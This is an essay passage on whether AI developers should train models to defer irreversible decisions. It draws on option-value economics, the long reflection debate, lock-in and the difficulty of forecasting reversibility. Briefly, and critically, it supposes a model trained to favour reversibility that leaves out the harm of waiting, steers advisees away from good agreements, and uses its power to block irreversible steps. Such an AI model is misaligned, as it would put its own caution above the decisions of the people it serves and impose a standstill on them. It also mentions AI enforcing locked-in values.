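Anthropic and OpenAI already ask their models to do some of this. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to weigh how reversible a harm is and not to undermine people's ability to oversee, correct and retrain AI systems during the current period of development. They advise extreme caution about giving AI systems power that nobody could later take back, and want to avoid such decisions for now. They expect to make mistakes and want to be able to fix them, which is close to the case for deferral.

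OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar commitment to keeping people in control of how AI is used and how developers shape its behaviour. It favours reversible steps for models that act in the world, and it bars models from treating self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals in their own right.

In both documents, the people who make corrections are mostly alive now, such as a user who restores a deleted file or a developer who retrains a model. Neither document gives a rule for a plan that people could reverse in 2030 but not in 2126. To train for deferral over a century, a developer would have to extend principles the companies wrote for much shorter periods.

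LawAI, an organisation that works on law and AI, proposes something similar called "radical optionality", which means preserving democratic governments' ability to make good decisions about AI that could transform society. LawAI argues that some policies would do this without hindering innovation much, so little would be lost by waiting. Delaying a decision often has larger downsides.

### When is it worth waiting?

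Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. They found that if people may later learn how valuable the area is, a decision-maker should count the chance to use that knowledge as a benefit of delaying development. This holds even for a decision-maker who doesn't dislike risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

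Suppose an irreversible act has a 60% chance of being worth +100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100. Acting now has an expected value of 60 − 40 = 20. Waiting subtracts 10 and provides a second opinion on whether the act is good.

If the second opinion is right 80% of the time, the decision-maker will go ahead with a good act 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8) and with a bad one 8% of the time (0.4 × 0.2). Waiting is then worth 48 − 8 = 40, or 30 after subtracting 10 for the delay, which is more than the 60 − 40 = 20 from acting now. If the opinion is right only 65% of the time, waiting is worth 39 − 14 − 10 = 15, which is less than acting now.

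| How often the second opinion is right | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | Wait |
| 80% | 30 | Wait |
| 70% | 20 | Either |
| 65% | 15 | Act now |
| 50% | 10 | Act now |

In the last row, the opinion is no better than a coin toss, so the decision-maker ignores it, acts anyway, and is 10 worse off for having obtained it.

Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step. The OECD explains that this value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If people could undo the step for free, they could start now and stop if the second opinion was unfavourable. If nobody will learn anything during the delay, waiting only costs money.

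A positive quasi-option value isn't enough to justify waiting, because it covers only what the learning is worth if people preserve the option. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes it from a measure associated with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, which is the net value of preserving the option. With a 65% accurate opinion, the learning is worth 5 but the delay loses 10. A developer who rewarded a model for every delay that brought new information would teach it to wait too often.

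*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the prospect of learning favours the more flexible choice in more cases than economists had recognised, but that this rule fails when people are very reluctant to accept less in one period in return for more in another.

People can apply the idea in simple cases. In *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, participants chose an investment portfolio and then made further investments. Those who expected more information before the later decisions started with positions that were easier to reverse, as Henry's theory predicts. This is encouraging for a developer who wants evaluators to judge whether to wait, although an investment game is much simpler than a waste repository.

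### Could humanity wait before deciding?

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted the most ambitious form of deferral, the "long reflection". Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to a very low level, then spend a long time working out what is valuable before taking any major irreversible steps. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) cites a Global Priorities Institute research agenda that gives spreading to the stars as an example of such a step. Ord's examples include genetically improving human biology. He suggests a reflection of centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

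The economist Robin Hanson argues against the proposal in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*. His main point is that irreversible change is common. Many people make similar small choices, and within a few decades these add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war.

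Living under such a government would also change what people value. Hanson expects them to get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever, and a period meant to keep humanity from getting stuck would become permanent.

Other critics doubt that people would think well under these conditions. Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, argues that nobody can solve moral philosophy in a vacuum, and asks why people who could spend 10,000 years on it would ever want to stop. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* raises the concern that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress.

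One reply in *Robin Hanson on the long reflection*, an online discussion, is that Hanson has different values. He doesn't object to a future with very little of what people now care about, so he sees less reason to steer away from one. That may explain his lack of enthusiasm, but it doesn't show how anyone could hold back ordinary change without a world government. Ord would prefer the fewest binding international rules that could stop one or two countries from endangering everybody. Those rules might prevent a nuclear war, but they wouldn't stop the gradual changes that Hanson describes.

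MacAskill has since made the idea less demanding. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes a "waystation", a society on track for a very good future without yet knowing what that future looks like. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.) The long reflection is only one possible version of this waystation. Such a society might have a very low risk of catastrophe, ways to avoid war, and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

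This approach doesn't require anyone to stop history, but it's harder to turn into training data, because an evaluator can judge whether a canister is retrievable much more easily than whether a plan will help better arguments win over several decades. MacAskill calls his list provisional and leaves the details to later essays.

Much shorter delays avoid most of Hanson's criticism, because he accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time before an important decision. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. AI might also speed up the thinking that a delay is meant to allow, though perhaps not all of it. Stefan Torges argues in a November 2026 essay for Forethought that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming".

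### Would later judges choose better?

Later judges will almost certainly know more facts. People in 2060 will have decades of measurements from the waste canisters. It's less clear that they will have better values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that most people probably won't come to agree on what is good and act on it, even with superintelligent advisers.

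MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think today's agreement about health and wealth is much evidence that people share the same values. Health and wealth help with almost any goal, so people who want quite different things can agree on them. As technology lets people pursue their goals further, those goals may diverge. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people who set off from the same spot. After ten metres the two must still be close, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart.

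Better advice may not fix this. People may choose AI advisers that share their outlook, as politicians do with human advisers, or reject conclusions they would reach if they were better informed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the difficulty of persuading them with that of explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

Moral progress may not continue either. Many groups that suffered discrimination won better treatment by campaigning for it, but chickens can't campaign, and neither can people who don't exist yet. Judges in 2126 will therefore have to consider the people of 2226 without hearing from them, just as evaluators now have to do for the people of 2126.

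Waiting can be worthwhile even if later judges don't agree on everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse think groups with different values could sometimes trade. If one group wanted a pleasant life in the Milky Way and another wanted to fill other galaxies with as much happiness as possible, both could get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* adds that a wider range of values among the powerful makes trade possible and plausibly improves reflection, but also makes conflict more likely.

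Deferring can also make sense even if later judges are no wiser. People in 2126 will live with the repository, and they will know better than anyone now what they want done with it. A developer who aims to respect their wishes has a stronger case for waiting than one who thinks there is a correct answer that people in 2126 might miss.

### Who will the later judges be?

Deferring a decision assumes that today's choices won't settle it by determining who the later judges are. Lock-in, a state in which people can no longer reverse a decision or set of values, would break that assumption. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that people can also be stuck with a decision that someone could reverse but never will, as when a ruler could call an election at any time but has no intention of doing so. MacAskill prefers the definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel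 and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of society is locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has fallen sharply.

Until now, rulers have eventually died, and they have been unable to fix the next generation's values. MacAskill describes how advanced AI could change that. A dominant government could train an AI system to enforce a constitution and store copies of that system in several places. It could later reload the original system to check whether newer ones still followed the constitution. People might also choose the values of AI systems and, eventually, of their own children. A government would not need to surveil a population designed to support it, because nobody would want to rebel.

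Lock-in can happen in stages. A government that can hold power for ten years might use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come long before anyone has the technology to hold power indefinitely. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power from people.

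Even a moderate risk of this can make it worse to wait. In the second-opinion example, suppose later judges would be right 90% of the time by today's best standards, but there is a 30% chance that people with opposite aims will take power and be right only 10% of the time. Later judgment would then be right 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), below the 70% needed to justify waiting. With these accuracy rates, waiting is justified only if the risk of a takeover is under 25%.

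AI training can influence later judges in ways much gentler than a takeover. If people spend decades taking advice from AI systems, the judgments developers train on now will affect how those people think. The developer would then be deferring to judges it had helped to educate. Parents and schools also shape later judges, but children can hear other views and reject what they learned. A developer could preserve some of that freedom by training models to present opposing arguments fairly and by not training every model on the same evaluators' values.

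Institutions can also make it easier for later judges to change course. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill recommends that major new institutions for governing AI expire unless people reauthorise them. His model is Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat began under interim agreements. An expiry date protects later people only if whoever holds power in the meantime can't remove it.

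### Can every decision wait?

Postponing a decision has consequences. Keeping nuclear waste in casks above ground leaves later people free to bury it, but somebody has to guard the casks until they do. If a government collapses in 2080, its successors will inherit waste that an earlier generation could have buried. The OECD notes that both the benefits of a policy and its costs may be irreversible. For example, money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but the cuts may prevent the permanent loss of a species.

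The calculation of the value of waiting can account for this, as long as the losses from waiting include the harm that happens meanwhile. With an opinion that is right 80% of the time, waiting is worthwhile only if those losses are less than 20. A model trained to prefer whatever looks most reversible would leave them out. It would tend to favour the status quo, and if it had the power to block irreversible steps, it could enforce the kind of permanent standstill that Hanson fears.

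Some opportunities also disappear once people know more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares them to insurance, which nobody can buy after the house has burned down. Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of dominating the world through advanced AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. If each country values every tenfold increase in resources equally, the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1). Agreeing now to share equally would give each 5,000.

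Once one side is sure of winning, it has no selfish reason to share. The two governments therefore have to reach any agreement before they know which of them will win. An AI adviser trained to always recommend waiting for more information would steer them away from an agreement that both prefer and that would leave power less concentrated.

Deciding early is still dangerous, because people may not understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought favours allowing some early agreements with safeguards. For example, people might be allowed to commit only 10% of their future resources, or a later AI system might cancel agreements that were clearly unwise when people made them.

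Agreements can also come up for review, as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty did after 30 years. But if both sides know that an agreement will soon end, each may race to be stronger when they renegotiate. Agreements like these would defer part of a decision, and evaluators could judge how much is deferred without ranking possible futures.

Even preventing human extinction involves more than keeping options open, though it seems like the clearest case for acting now because extinction leaves no later human judges. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If that didn't happen, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at around 50%. Together, these estimates leave at most about a 25% chance that it would stay empty. Preventing extinction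 would then mainly affect who lives here, and it would be an improvement only if humans would do better than their replacements. A developer who trained an AI to treat it as an improvement would be training on that judgment, even if most evaluators would probably accept it readily.

### How can anyone tell what is reversible?

Judging whether people can reverse a plan requires a forecast, and experts can get such forecasts badly wrong. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, the American thermonuclear test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and caused deaths. The designers were predicting how a physical device would behave only moments into the future, and an evaluator who relied on their forecast would have rated the test much safer than it was.

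Many decisions that each seem safe can together carry a large risk. An evaluator might correctly judge that each of 100 policies has only a 1% chance of causing an irreversible change. If the risks are independent, there is still a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) that at least one policy will cause such a change. The changes that worry Hanson are even harder to catch, because each step may be easy to reverse on its own while the combined effect is not. Developers usually collect ratings of single answers, which would miss these cumulative effects. Evaluators would also need to judge groups of decisions together, such as everything a model has recommended to a government over several years.

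It is usually easier to forecast whether a plan can be reversed than to forecast everything it will cause. To judge whether people in 2060 could retrieve buried waste, an evaluator needs to know about the canisters, the rock and the cost of digging, but not how many people will live nearby in 2126 or how much their lives should count. Engineers can test part of her forecast within a few years and correct her if she is wrong.

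The forecast becomes harder when reversing a plan depends on people's willingness as well as their tools. A government in 2060 might be able to reopen a repository easily but refuse because of the expense, or because voters have forgotten why it mattered. A developer could ask evaluators separately whether later people could reverse a plan and whether they probably would. Engineers can help check whether people could, but not whether they would, because that depends on politics decades ahead.
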